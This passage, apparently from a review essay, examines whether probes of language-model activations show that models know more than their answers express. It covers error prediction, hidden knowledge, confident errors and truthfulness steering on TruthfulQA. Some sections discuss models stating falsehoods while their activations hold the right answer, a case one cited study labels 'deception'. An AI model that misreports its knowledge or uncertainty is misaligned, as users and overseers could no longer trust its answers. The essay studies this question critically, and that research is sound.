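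On programming problems, the probes often had only a small advantage over surface features. The probe for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B scored 0.91, while the classifier that used only the words in the problem scored 0.86. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the word classifier did better, with 0.83 against the probe's 0.81.

The study also varied how much GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, reasoned in writing before it answered. From the lowest setting to the highest, the model's accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small nonlinear network reached 0.76 at the highest setting, so the activations may still contain some of the information in a form that a linear probe can't read. But the network was much worse than the linear probe at predicting what share of the model's attempts would succeed. Its predictions had a rank correlation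 of 0.11 with the true share, compared with 0.40 for the linear probe.

Some decline is unsurprising because the probe reads the activations before the model reasons, and that reasoning can correct a mistake or introduce one. When a model reasons at length, its uncertainty at the end of the question is a poor substitute for its uncertainty at the final answer. If a low early score is followed by a firm answer, the reasoning may simply have resolved the doubt.

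The activations also contain information about how hard people find a problem. One dataset rates difficulty using school students' results in a mathematics competition. Probes predicted these ratings with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but predicted the models' own success rates with correlations of only 0.40 to 0.64. An error probe's predictions might therefore partly reflect general difficulty. They also reflect something more, because the probe predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than the human ratings did at every reasoning setting.

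### Probes that read the answer

A probe has more information to use once the model has written an answer. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had two versions each of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B write free-form answers, and searched for the token positions where errors were easiest to predict. Their ten datasets included trivia, mathematics and the sentiment of film reviews.

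Earlier studies usually read activations at the last token of the reply or of the prompt. Orgad and colleagues instead used a language model to locate the answer within the reply automatically, and read activations at its tokens, such as those of "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...". They found that errors were fairly predictable right after the question, less so as the reply began, and most predictable at the answer tokens.

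The table compares the AUROC of four measures on three of the datasets. The lowest token score is the smallest logit among the answer tokens. A logit is the number that the model converts into a token's probability. WinoBias tests whether a model relies on gender stereotypes to decide whom a pronoun refers to.

| Measure | Mistral: trivia | WinoBias | Math | Llama: trivia | WinoBias | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
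| Lowest token score in the answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| P(True) | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The probe at the last answer token performs best throughout, but it reads an activation that the model computes only after choosing that token. The activation therefore came too late to change the answer, though it could still influence a later hedge.

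The probe at the end of the question doesn't have this problem, but on trivia it ranked answers only about as well as the model's own token scores. Two measures with equal AUROC can still flag different answers, so the activations might contain information that the token scores lack, but these figures provide little evidence of that. On WinoBias, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.80 or more, while the token scores were close to useless.

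Orgad and colleagues then trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the others. Most of the AUROCs were above 0.5, though the scoring also gave credit to probes whose predictions were consistently backwards. But the probes generally had little advantage in AUROC over the lowest token score, which needs no training. The exceptions were mostly pairs of datasets that call for similar skills, such as trivia and questions about movie roles.

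Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have no universal way of encoding truthfulness, but several ways that are each specific to a skill. Their results are better evidence against a universal encoding than for skill-specific ones, because probes that had merely learned the quirks of their own datasets would also fail to transfer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues similarly found that a direction learned from trivia worked on other factual questions but failed on word problems. Its success on simple arithmetic doesn't fit neatly with a division by skill, and neither does an unexplained case of transfer from trivia to mathematics in Orgad and colleagues' results.

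### Errors that recur and errors that vary

One wrong answer isn't enough to tell whether a model would give it every time or gave it by chance. Orgad and colleagues therefore sampled 30 answers to each trivia question at a temperature of 1, which means picking each token at random in proportion to its probability. They sorted the questions by the pattern of answers into categories that cover 96% of the errors Mistral 7B Instruct made. Then they trained probes to recognize each pattern from the model's activations when it answers at temperature zero.

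| Pattern over 30 samples | Probe's AUROC across four models |
|---|---|
| Declines to answer at least half the time | 0.85–0.88 |
| Gives the right answer at least half the time | 0.81–0.88 |
| Gives the same wrong answer at least half the time | 0.59–0.67 |
| Gives a right and a wrong answer about equally often | 0.61–0.68 |
| Gives more than ten different answers | 0.84–0.90 |

The probes easily detected questions that the model answered with scattered guesses. They were much worse at detecting questions that repeatedly drew the same wrong answer, the pattern that best fits a confident falsehood. Each probe had to separate one pattern from all the others combined, so the low scores don't prove that repeated errors look like right answers internally. Still, a probe can get a good overall AUROC by detecting guesses while missing many of the errors that a model makes most consistently.

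### Predicting an error and finding the right answer

A low score on the question about Yokozuna doesn't reveal that the right answer is 1966, because the probe didn't compare different years. To show that a model's activations contain the right answer, researchers have to compare different answers to the same question and check whether the right one scores highest.

If a model's activations contain only uncertainty, that uncertainty is all a confident error could misreport, and an accurate reply would be "I'm not sure". The model could have given a better reply only if it also had access to the right answer.

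Orgad and colleagues tested for the right answer by having their probe score all 30 sampled answers and choosing the one with the highest score. For Mistral 7B Instruct, this raised accuracy on all three tasks they tried. In some groups of questions, the gain was 30 to 40 points. One such group consisted of questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time but gave the right one at least once. Orgad and colleagues take this as evidence that a model can encode the right answer and still consistently give a wrong one. Large gains also appeared where right and wrong answers were about equally common, and where there were many different answers. (For this last group, the paper names the subtype in which no sample was right. It presumably means the other subtype, since no method of choosing could help without a right answer to choose.)

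The gain for repeated errors is less striking than it sounds because the researchers formed that group from questions where the most common answer was wrong, so a majority vote almost always fails there. Any method that sometimes picks a less common answer will beat it. The improvement across all questions is a fairer measure. *Inside-Out*, a later study by some of the same researchers, reports this measure for a hard set of factual questions.

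That study also sets out what it would mean for a model to know more than it expresses. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge in terms of pairs of answers. For a question *q*, take every pair of a right answer *a* and a plausible wrong answer *b*. Given some method *S* of scoring answers, the model's knowledge is the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

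K(q; S) = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, b)) / (total number of pairs)

In one example, Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, had to name the company that produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW also makes an engine called the B58. Among the candidate answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" were right, while "BMW", "BMW Group", "BMW engines" and "Stellantis" were wrong, which gives eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. Answer probability ranked the right answer higher in three of the eight pairs, so K, the share of pairs ordered correctly, was 0.375. K was 0.625 with P(True) as the score, and 1 with a linear probe.

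A K of 1 counts as full knowledge, but it requires only that the probe rank the answers in the right order. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" a probability of 0.465 and "Volvo" 0.080, barely above the 0.065 for "BMW Group". Without the ranking, those probabilities would hardly suggest that the model knew the answer.

Gekhman and colleagues define a model as having hidden knowledge if a score that uses its internal computations yields a higher average K than every score that uses only its output probabilities. They call these internal and external scores. They tested Gemma, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, product makers, book authors and record labels. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and had another language model mark them. If the reference answer never appeared, they added it to the list.

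The internal score came from a probe that read the question and a proposed answer together. It beat all three external scores (answer probability, length-adjusted answer probability, and P(True)) for every model and every type of question. The relative gap between the probe and the best external score averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. If the best external score had an average K of 0.50, a relative gap of 40% would put the probe's at 0.70, so the figure doesn't mean that 40% of the model's knowledge was hidden.

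Some of this gap may come from how the comparison was made. The definition requires the probe to beat every possible external score, but the researchers tried only three. They also trained the probe on labeled answers to other questions, whereas the external scores used the model without further training. P(True) was the best external score in every case, and it accounts for Llama's small gap. Anyone can therefore get much of the information a model fails to put into its answers without a probe, by proposing an answer and asking the model to check it.

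For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2% when the model also had to give that answer a probability below 1%. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. But for most of the questions where sampling failed, the probe didn't rank the reference answer first either.

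The comparison with a word on the tip of the tongue also obscures where the probe's information comes from. The probe can favor "Volvo Buses" only after those words are in the model's input. On a run that ends in "BMW", the model never computes the activation that the probe uses to score "Volvo Buses". *Inside-Out* gives good evidence that models can recognize answers they rarely or never produce, but recognizing an answer in the input doesn't show that the answer was available to the model when it generated a different one.

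The gain also depends on whether the list includes the right answer. The models' average accuracy was 21.2% when they answered at temperature zero and 23.7% when the probe chose among the 1,000 samples. It rose to 32.0% when the researchers made sure that the list always included the reference answer. The first increase, 2.5 percentage points, is a more realistic estimate of what a probe adds on hard factual questions than the gains of 30 to 40 points in selected groups.

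In both studies, a program outside the model read the activations, compared the scores and picked the answer, so the higher accuracy shows how useful the information is to someone with a probe. All of the probe studies described here show only that information can be decoded at a particular position and for particular questions, not that the model uses it. For Yokozuna, that position came before the answer, so the model could have used what the probe found there.

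## Studies that check what the probes are reading

The probe in the Yokozuna example may have detected something other than uncertainty. It may have detected that Mistral had stored very little about Yokozuna, or that wrestlers' birth years are hard for any model. A probe can also succeed because of its training labels, or even by computing the right answer itself. Researchers can test these explanations because each implies that the probe should fail under different conditions.

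### Recalling something and being right

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, and only incidentally whether the answer is true. A model asked where an obscure person was born may have nothing to recall and produce a plausible city. If it is asked where Barack Obama was born, it may answer Chicago because the two names often appear together in its training text. This is wrong, but the model reaches it in much the same way as it would a right answer.

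To separate the two kinds of error, they had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 factual sentences built from Wikidata, a public database. They then ran each sentence again while blocking attention to the subject's tokens, so that the position producing the answer could not read "Barack Obama" directly. They measured how much this changed the model's output probabilities, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the original distribution, Q is the one with attention blocked, and M is the average of the two, then

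JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

where KL(P ‖ M) is the average of log(P/M), weighted by P. The result is zero if blocking changes nothing, and it grows as the two distributions move apart.

The cutoff was the average change for right answers. Wrong answers that changed more than this count as associated hallucinations, and the rest as unassociated hallucinations. Llama gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. Since the cutoff is an average, some right answers must fall below it, so the unassociated group probably includes wrong answers for which the model drew on the subject to some degree.

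Inside Llama, associated errors looked much like right answers. The activations at the subject's name were about equally large for both, but around 5% smaller in the middle layers for unassociated errors. Attention in those layers also carried about as much information about the subject to the last token for associated errors as for right answers. As a result, the activations at the last token varied widely from question to question, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 by layer 25. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) For unassociated errors the average was about 0.5, because little information about the subject had reached the last token. The attention result partly follows from the method, since the researchers used attention to sort the errors. But they found the same pattern when they instead corrupted the activations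 at the subject or at the last token.

The table shows how well three scores separate each kind of error from right answers, as AUROC.

| Score | Associated: Llama | Associated: Mistral | Unassociated: Llama | Unassociated: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last token | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

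A probe's overall score depends heavily on which kind of error dominates the test set. Among the least popular subjects, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors and only 1% were associated errors. Among the most popular, the figures were 34% and 14%. Associated errors, which probes detect poorly, are therefore concentrated on the subjects people are most likely to ask about.

Cheang and colleagues also trained Llama to refuse, using 1,000 unassociated errors paired with refusals and 1,000 right answers left unchanged. On new questions, the trained model refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors, 28% of those that had led to associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, so it was no more likely to refuse an associated error than a right answer. When trained on associated errors instead, it still refused only 33% of the questions that had led to them.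 This result comes from an altered model, but it suggests that the original had no clear signal from which to learn to tell associated errors from right answers.

Defenders of probes can argue that weak recall is a form of uncertainty. People who can't remember a birth year are unsure of it, so a probe that detects weak recall would also detect doubt. This argument is reasonable for unassociated errors, which may still be misreports, but not for associated errors, where the model does recall something. The probe's 0.69 on associated errors in Llama shows that the activations contained only a little information that the answer probability lacked, and most of these errors look sincere.

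### Predicting errors from outside the model

Public Wikipedia page views predicted unassociated errors almost as well as the probe did. If outsiders can predict a model's errors equally well without seeing its activations, the probe may be measuring the difficulty of the question rather than anything particular to the model.

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained whole models to predict whether answers to MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, would be correct. Given only the question, Llama 3 70B predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5 72B, a model of similar size, predicted Llama's success with 78.2% accuracy. These results are limited evidence about whether Llama has an advantage in predicting its own success, because it answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so a program that always predicted success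 would have been about as accurate as either model.

When Xiao and colleagues let the predictors also see Llama's answer, Qwen judged it more accurately than Llama did. They attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subject matter, since it scores 83.5% on MMLU. They also trained one 8-billion-parameter model on the records of eight models. On average, its AUROC was 0.041 higher than that of eight separate predictors, each trained only on the record of the model it had to judge. Much of what makes an answer likely to be wrong must therefore be common to many models, which agrees with Kadavath and colleagues' comparison of two models.

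The words of a question are sometimes enough to predict what a probe predicts. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared probes on five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, against TF-IDF, a simple method that represents a text by the words it contains and gives rare words more weight. The probes predicted whether ten sampled answers to a question would differ in meaning more than usual, so they were predicting inconsistency rather than error.

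On factual questions, probes typically became informative after one or two layers. But in nine of eleven combinations of model and dataset, the probe at that early layer did no better than TF-IDF. For the 7B chat model on questions about popular subjects, the early probe had an AUROC of 0.80, TF-IDF had 0.84, and the probe at the best layer had 0.88. Probes at the best layer beat TF-IDF in every combination reported, but Ghosh and colleagues had excluded any combination in which no layer did so. Their results are good evidence against drawing strong conclusions from the early probes, but weaker evidence that later layers add information.

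#### Questions on which models disagree

The choice of questions could also explain why a probe trained on a model's own activations predicts its success no better than a probe trained on another model's activations. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2). It compared probes that predicted each model's success from its own activations at the end of the question with probes that used another model's activations at the same point. On the full test sets, the model's own activations gave little or no advantage. But any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe that had learned to detect whether Llama knew an answer would usually be right about Qwen as well.

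They then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, the model's own activations now gave about 5% better predictions for all three models and datasets. The advantage appeared in the early to middle layers and grew with depth. There was no advantage on mathematics.

The size of this gap is hard to interpret because the test also puts the outsider at a disadvantage. If Llama is right and Qwen is wrong, any sign in Llama's activations that it knows the answer will push the prediction for Qwen in the wrong direction. But this can happen only if activations contain something specific to each model, so the gap is evidence of private information, even if 5% overstates how much. All the probes also did considerably worse on these questions than on the full sets. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the private part concerns memory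 retrieval. This fits well with the results on recall, because another model's activations can show that a fact is obscure without showing whether this particular model stored it.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a related advantage for models' written explanations. A model's explanation of its own answer helped predict its behavior better than an explanation from a model in another family that gave the same answer. This held for every family tested, including Gemma 3, whose models don't write out hidden reasoning they could draw on later. The result is about predicting behavior in general, not about whether a model's answer is right.

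Even a perfect tie would be evidence only against privileged information, meaning information that no outsider has. It would not show whether the model used what the probe read. Network B would still use *u* to decide when to decline, even if another network could detect hard questions just as well. A model whose uncertainty is based on public signs of difficulty is still uncertain, and it can misreport that uncertainty in an answer.

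### An advantage that comes from labels

When a probe is more accurate than the model's answers, researchers have often taken this as a sign that the model has knowledge its answers don't reflect. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper et al., 2023) examined where probes and answers disagree in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. It used three sets of two-answer questions: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions from web searches), SciQ (science exam questions) and CREAK (true or false statements). For each question, it recorded the probability that the model's output gave to the right answer and the probability that a linear probe gave to it when run on the question paired with each possible answer.

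They divided each probability scale into thirds and defined three kinds of disagreement:

- **Confabulation**: the model is confidently wrong (below 1/3 on the right answer) and the probe is unsure (between 1/3 and 2/3).
- **"Deception"**: the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right (above 2/3).
- **Heterogeneity**: one of them is confidently right and the other is unsure, so that each does better on different questions.

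Liu and colleagues keep the word "deception" because earlier papers used it, and say they don't mean to attribute any intention to the models. Deception is the only one of the three categories in which the activations seem to contain the right answer while the model confidently gives the wrong one.

"Deception" cases were rare on BoolQ and SciQ. The model was right and the probe wrong there nearly as often as the reverse, and in most disagreements at least one of them was unsure. Only CREAK produced a substantial number of these cases, along with many in which the probe was confidently wrong instead. Both models scored 50–51% on CREAK, about what guessing would achieve, while the probes scored 63.5% and 71.0%. The models may simply have handled the prompt badly. Liu and colleagues used one prompt format per experiment and think a better one would probably change the distribution on CREAK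 considerably.

A better-calibrated probe can get more questions right than the model without assigning a high probability to any answer. Suppose a model answers "yes" to 100 questions with 90% confidence, but "yes" is right for only 45 of them. A probe trained on answers labeled by researchers can learn that this pattern of activations slightly favors "no", and give "no" a probability of 55%. The probe then gets 55 questions right and the model 45. This difference doesn't show that the model knew the answers and said otherwise, because the probe only slightly favored "no" and learned those odds from the researchers' labels.

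The labels also mattered in practice. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL itself on correct answers, it was more accurate than the probe on the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 points on CREAK. The probe stayed ahead only on BoolQ, by 1.7 points. Averaging the probe's probabilities with the model's own beat the probe alone in four of six cases. On SciQ, GPT-J's accuracy was 84.1% on its own, 88.6% with the probe and 90.5% with the average of the two, so the model's output contained useful information that the probe had missed.

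The model could still be misreporting its uncertainty. A misreport would look just like confabulation, where the probe indicates uncertainty but the model answers confidently. But the model may not contain the uncertainty estimate that the probe produces, as with the probe on network A. Comparing the probe with a classifier trained on the same labels but given only the model's output probabilities can at least show whether the labels alone explain the probe's advantage.

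### A probe that does the sum itself

Training can also give a probe abilities that the model doesn't have. A flexible probe might memorize its examples, or compute the property it is supposed to detect from simpler information in the activations. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to check for this. For a probe that identifies parts of speech, the control task assigns a random label to each word in the vocabulary, so that "dog" might belong to class 3 wherever it appears. The model's activations shouldn't encode these random labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have learned them itself. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe is accurate but has low selectivity, its accuracy may come mostly from what the probe learned in training rather than from what the model encodes.

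The problem is especially clear in arithmetic, where a probe could in principle add the two numbers itself. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B sums of two three-digit numbers and read its activations at the equals sign. The model gets only about 1% of such sums wrong, so they selected a set of 800 balanced between right and wrong answers. They trained one set of probes to predict the first digit the model would write and another to predict the correct first digit.

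Both sets of probes exceeded 90% accuracy in the last few of the model's 26 layers. Since half of the model's answers were wrong, a probe for the correct digit that only copied the model's output would score about 50%. To pass 90%, a correct-digit probe has to find the correct digit for at least 80% of the sums the model got wrong.

To test whether the probes were adding the numbers themselves, Sun and colleagues trained probes on layer 5 to read the digits of the two numbers. These probes were 88–100% accurate, depending on the digit, but probes for the result did well only in much deeper layers. A probe that could add should have succeeded at layer 5, where the digits were already readable, so the later layers seem to contribute something. But later layers might also represent the digits in a form that makes the sum easier for a probe to complete. Sun and colleagues favor a middle position,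 in which the activations hold partial, noisy information about the correct result and the probe refines it.

They ran no control task. The usual kind, which would assign a random digit to each pair of numbers, would not help much, because any probe would fail on new pairs whether or not it could add. A more useful control would assign a random digit to each combination of the two hundreds digits. These sums have 36 such combinations, so the 560 training examples would cover each about 16 times. A probe could learn this table from the numbers in the question, but not from anything the model had computed about their sum. If probes learned the table as well as they learned the correct result, their success with the correct result would be much less impressive.

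The best defense of these probes is that one of the successful ones was so simple that it had little room to learn addition itself. It uses only two weight vectors to project the activation onto a plane, then reads the digit from the angle, like the hour on a clock face. It did about as well as a small neural network. An ordinary linear probe, which predicts the digit as a single weighted sum, failed in every layer.

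Error detectors trained on plain sums were also about 85% accurate on steps in written solutions to word problems. Sun and colleagues used one to find suspicious steps and prompted the model to redo them. The detector correctly flagged 178 wrong steps, but the model fixed at most 21 of them (11.8%). The prompt didn't include the digit that a probe had found, so the model had to recover it unaided. Information that a probe can easily extract just before the answer may therefore be of little use to the model, particularly when it becomes readable only in the last few layers.

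### Errors with no visible uncertainty

Models make some errors without showing the usual signs of doubt. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) sort errors by whether the model knows the right answer and whether it is certain of the wrong one. They tested for knowledge by sampling six answers to each question, and kept only questions for which all six were right or all six were wrong. By this standard, the three models knew about two thirds of the answers on TriviaQA and about a third on Natural Questions, a set of real web searches.

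The researchers then asked the known questions again with different instructions. Some asked for accuracy, some imitated ordinary users, and some introduced typing errors or a character who only needs to pass a test. The models now answered between 4% and 14% of the questions incorrectly, depending on the model and the instructions. For example, Llama 3.1 8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

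Simhi and colleagues measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, its lead over the runner-up, and semantic entropy, which is high when sampled answers differ in meaning. For each measure, they chose the cutoff that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions fell on the certain side of the cutoff. The researchers call these errors certainty misalignment. They recurred across differently worded prompts more often than randomly chosen errors did, so they are unlikely to be just noise in the measures.

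Methods that detect errors through certainty did much worse on this group of errors than on errors in general, as expected, because the researchers had selected the group for high certainty. Linear probes did nearly as well as usual, which is more informative. Steering toward right answers also corrected more errors on known questions than on unknown ones, which supports the distinction between them.

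Saying that the model "knows the right answer" may claim too much, because producing "polar bear" under one prompt doesn't show that the answer was available on the run that produced "Arctic fox". These results also don't show what the probes detected. The probes may have detected doubt that all three measures of certainty missed, or signs of the kind of prompt and question that leads the model to answer wrongly.

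#### Unanimous and wrong

*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison for confident errors. Wang asked Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B about 6,100 questions from FinQA, a dataset of questions that require calculations from company filings. He counted an answer as confident if eight further samples all agreed with it. Depending on the model, 15–23% of the confident answers were wrong.

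| AUROC on confident answers (FinQA) | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single output signal | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Output signals combined, trained on labels | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Probe before the answer | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Probe on the written answer | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

The output signals are P(True) and three scores based on token probabilities. The second row gives the comparison needed after the results on calibration, because its classifier was trained on the same labels as the probe. The classifier still did considerably worse, so labels alone don't explain the probe's lead. The probe in the third row kept most of the advantage even though it read the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning or answer.

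Wang also ran two controls similar to control tasks. When he shuffled the labels, the probe's AUROC fell to about 0.5, which is chance level. But when he trained the probe on a copy of Qwen3 8B with random weights, it reached 0.625 on a pilot set of 800 questions. An untrained network's activations preserve some information about the words in its input, and certain words and formats are more common in questions answered incorrectly. Measured against 0.625 rather than 0.5, the probe's advantage is about half as large for Qwen and Gemma and even smaller for Llama.

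The probe's lead was largest for sign errors and for calculations in which the model had found the right figures but still reported a wrong value. A model that habitually misapplies an operation will do so on all eight further samples, and it will look certain because nothing in its calculation favors another answer. A probe trained on hundreds of such mistakes could learn to recognize the questions that trigger them, as the probe on network A does, even if no part of the model represents those questions as doubtful. This may explain the rest of the lead, and the probe's failure on a second financial dataset is consistent with it. Moving the probe from one dataset to the other lowered its AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16, and it then usually did worse than the output signals.

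Another possible explanation is that uncertainty takes different forms in different tasks, much as Orgad and colleagues proposed after their own probes failed to transfer. Decoding can't distinguish the two explanations, because both predict that a probe will work on the task it was trained on. They differ on whether removing what the probe reads would change how the model answers.

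## Inference-time intervention and the argument for misreporting

Researchers can test whether a model could use the information a probe reads by strengthening that information while the model answers. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) found directions in the activations of LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, that separate true answers from false ones. They then shifted the activations along those directions as the model wrote, and more of its answers were true. They concluded that models may represent how likely a claim is to be true even when they state a falsehood. A stronger interpretation is that the original false answers misreported the information the model had available.

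### TruthfulQA and its scoring

The results depend heavily on the test. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues call this an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that a model is likely to give because people often write it. They tested their first questions on GPT-3, discarded those it consistently answered correctly, and kept 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them.

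An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" to every question would score 100%. Lin and colleagues therefore also score whether an answer is informative. With a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, 58% of GPT-3's answers were true, but only 21% were both true and informative. A human participant scored 94% and 87%. Changing GPT-3's prompt had a large effect on how often its answers were true, but not on how often they were both true and informative.

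Li and colleagues used fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 to mark the answers, as is standard on this test. Their main score multiplies the truthfulness score by the informativeness score, and this product can exceed the share of answers that are both truthful and informative. 63% of GPT-3's answers were informative, so the product would be 37%, but only 21% were both true and informative.

The test also has a multiple-choice version, in which researchers compute the probability the model gives to each of several reference answers, without presenting the answers together. Li and colleagues count a question as answered correctly if a true answer gets the highest probability.

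### How the intervention works

LLaMA 7B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, or 1,024 heads in total. Each head produces a vector of 128 numbers at every token. Li and colleagues paired the TruthfulQA questions with their reference answers, which gave 5,918 pairs labeled true or false. They ran each pair through the model and stored every head's output at the last token of the answer.

Li and colleagues then trained a linear probe for each head on four fifths of the data and measured its accuracy on the rest. The probes for many heads did no better than chance. They ranked the heads by probe accuracy and selected the top *K* for intervention.

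For each chosen head, they averaged the outputs for true answers and the outputs for false answers. The direction from the false average to the true one is θ, which they call the mass mean shift. They also measured σ, the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction, which sets the scale of the push. The intervention adds ασθ to the output of each chosen head, where α is the strength:

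x_{l+1} = x_l + Σ_h Q_l^h ( Att_l^h(P_l^h x_l) + α σ_l^h θ_l^h )

Here x_l is the activation in the residual stream at layer *l*. The matrix P maps it into the smaller space of head *h*, Att brings in information from other tokens, and Q maps the result back into the stream. The formula omits the feed-forward step. For heads outside the best *K*, θ is zero. The model repeats the same addition for every token it generates.

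Li and colleagues chose K = 48 and α = 15 by trying a range of values on 81 questions. With α = 15, the intervention shifts each chosen head's activations by fifteen standard deviations. In most of their other experiments, they computed the directions from half of the questions and tested them on the other half.

Because the added vector never changes, it can be built into the model's weights as a constant. The steered model is therefore equivalent to a slightly altered model, much like a fine-tuned one.

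### The original results

The best probe, on the 18th head of the 14th layer, classified 83.3% of held-out answers correctly. Li and colleagues report a 40% gap between the accuracy of probes and that of the model's own answers. But the two accuracies come from different tasks. The probe classifies a finished answer it is given, while the model has to write one. Since about 56% of the reference answers are false, the probe could reach about 56% accuracy by labelling every answer false. The model has no such simple strategy unless it declines to answer.

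The table shows percentage scores before and after the intervention. Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA that other groups trained to follow instructions. For LLaMA, the researchers used only 5% of the questions to compute the directions.

| Model | True | True × informative | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 31.6 → 49.1 | 30.5 → 43.5 | 25.7 → 25.9 |
| Alpaca | 32.7 → 66.6 | 32.5 → 65.1 | 27.8 → 31.9 |
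| Vicuna | 55.6 → 88.6 | 51.5 → 74.0 | 33.3 → 38.9 |

The intervention made answers more truthful but sometimes less informative. As α grew, LLaMA answered "I have no comment" more often, and the product of the truthfulness and informativeness scores rose and then fell. Dividing the product by the truthfulness score gives informativeness, which fell from about 93% to 84% for Vicuna and barely changed for Alpaca.

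Li and colleagues also compared different directions, each at its own best strength. One was found with the method of Burns and colleagues, which doesn't use truth labels.

| Direction added to LLaMA 7B | α | True (%) | Multiple choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31.6 | 25.7 |
| Random | 20 | 32.3 | 25.8 |
| Label-free method | 5 | 34.7 | 26.2 |
| The probe's own weights | 15 | 36.3 | 27.0 |
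| Difference between averages | 20 | 45.1 | 28.8 |

A push of twenty standard deviations in a random direction changed almost nothing, so disturbance alone doesn't explain the gains. Pushing along the probe's weights, which were fitted to separate true answers from false ones, worked much less well than pushing along the difference between the averages. Li and colleagues suggest that the direction most correlated with truth may not be the one that causes truthful answers. Huang and Chang later found a similar mismatch in their vision transformer between what could be decoded and what influenced the output.

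Li and colleagues applied the TruthfulQA directions, unchanged, to other datasets. Multiple-choice accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU.

### Later versions and replications

Hoscilowicz, Wiacek and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention*, modified the original method by using small neural networks instead of linear probes to choose the heads, and by averaging activations over the last few tokens of an answer instead of using only the last one. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA was 33.5% with no intervention, 36.4% with the original method, and 50.2% with the new one. They did not score generated answers, so the result is little evidence of what the model would write.

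Their work also casts some doubt on how well the original method transfers. On Llama 2, the original method left accuracy on MMLU almost unchanged (38.5% to 38.6%) and slightly lowered it on ARC, a set of reasoning questions, but raised it from 27.3% to 30.5% on OpenBookQA. The new version raised accuracy on all three by 2 to 7 points.

Other groups have obtained gains with related methods, so the basic result is not limited to the first LLaMA. *LinEAS* (2025) reports increases of almost 5% and 7% on two multiple-choice scores. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports higher products of truthfulness and informativeness on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a study of methods for making models unlearn material, found that a truth vector consistently improved TruthfulQA scores for two 7-billion-parameter models, while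 a random vector helped only slightly.

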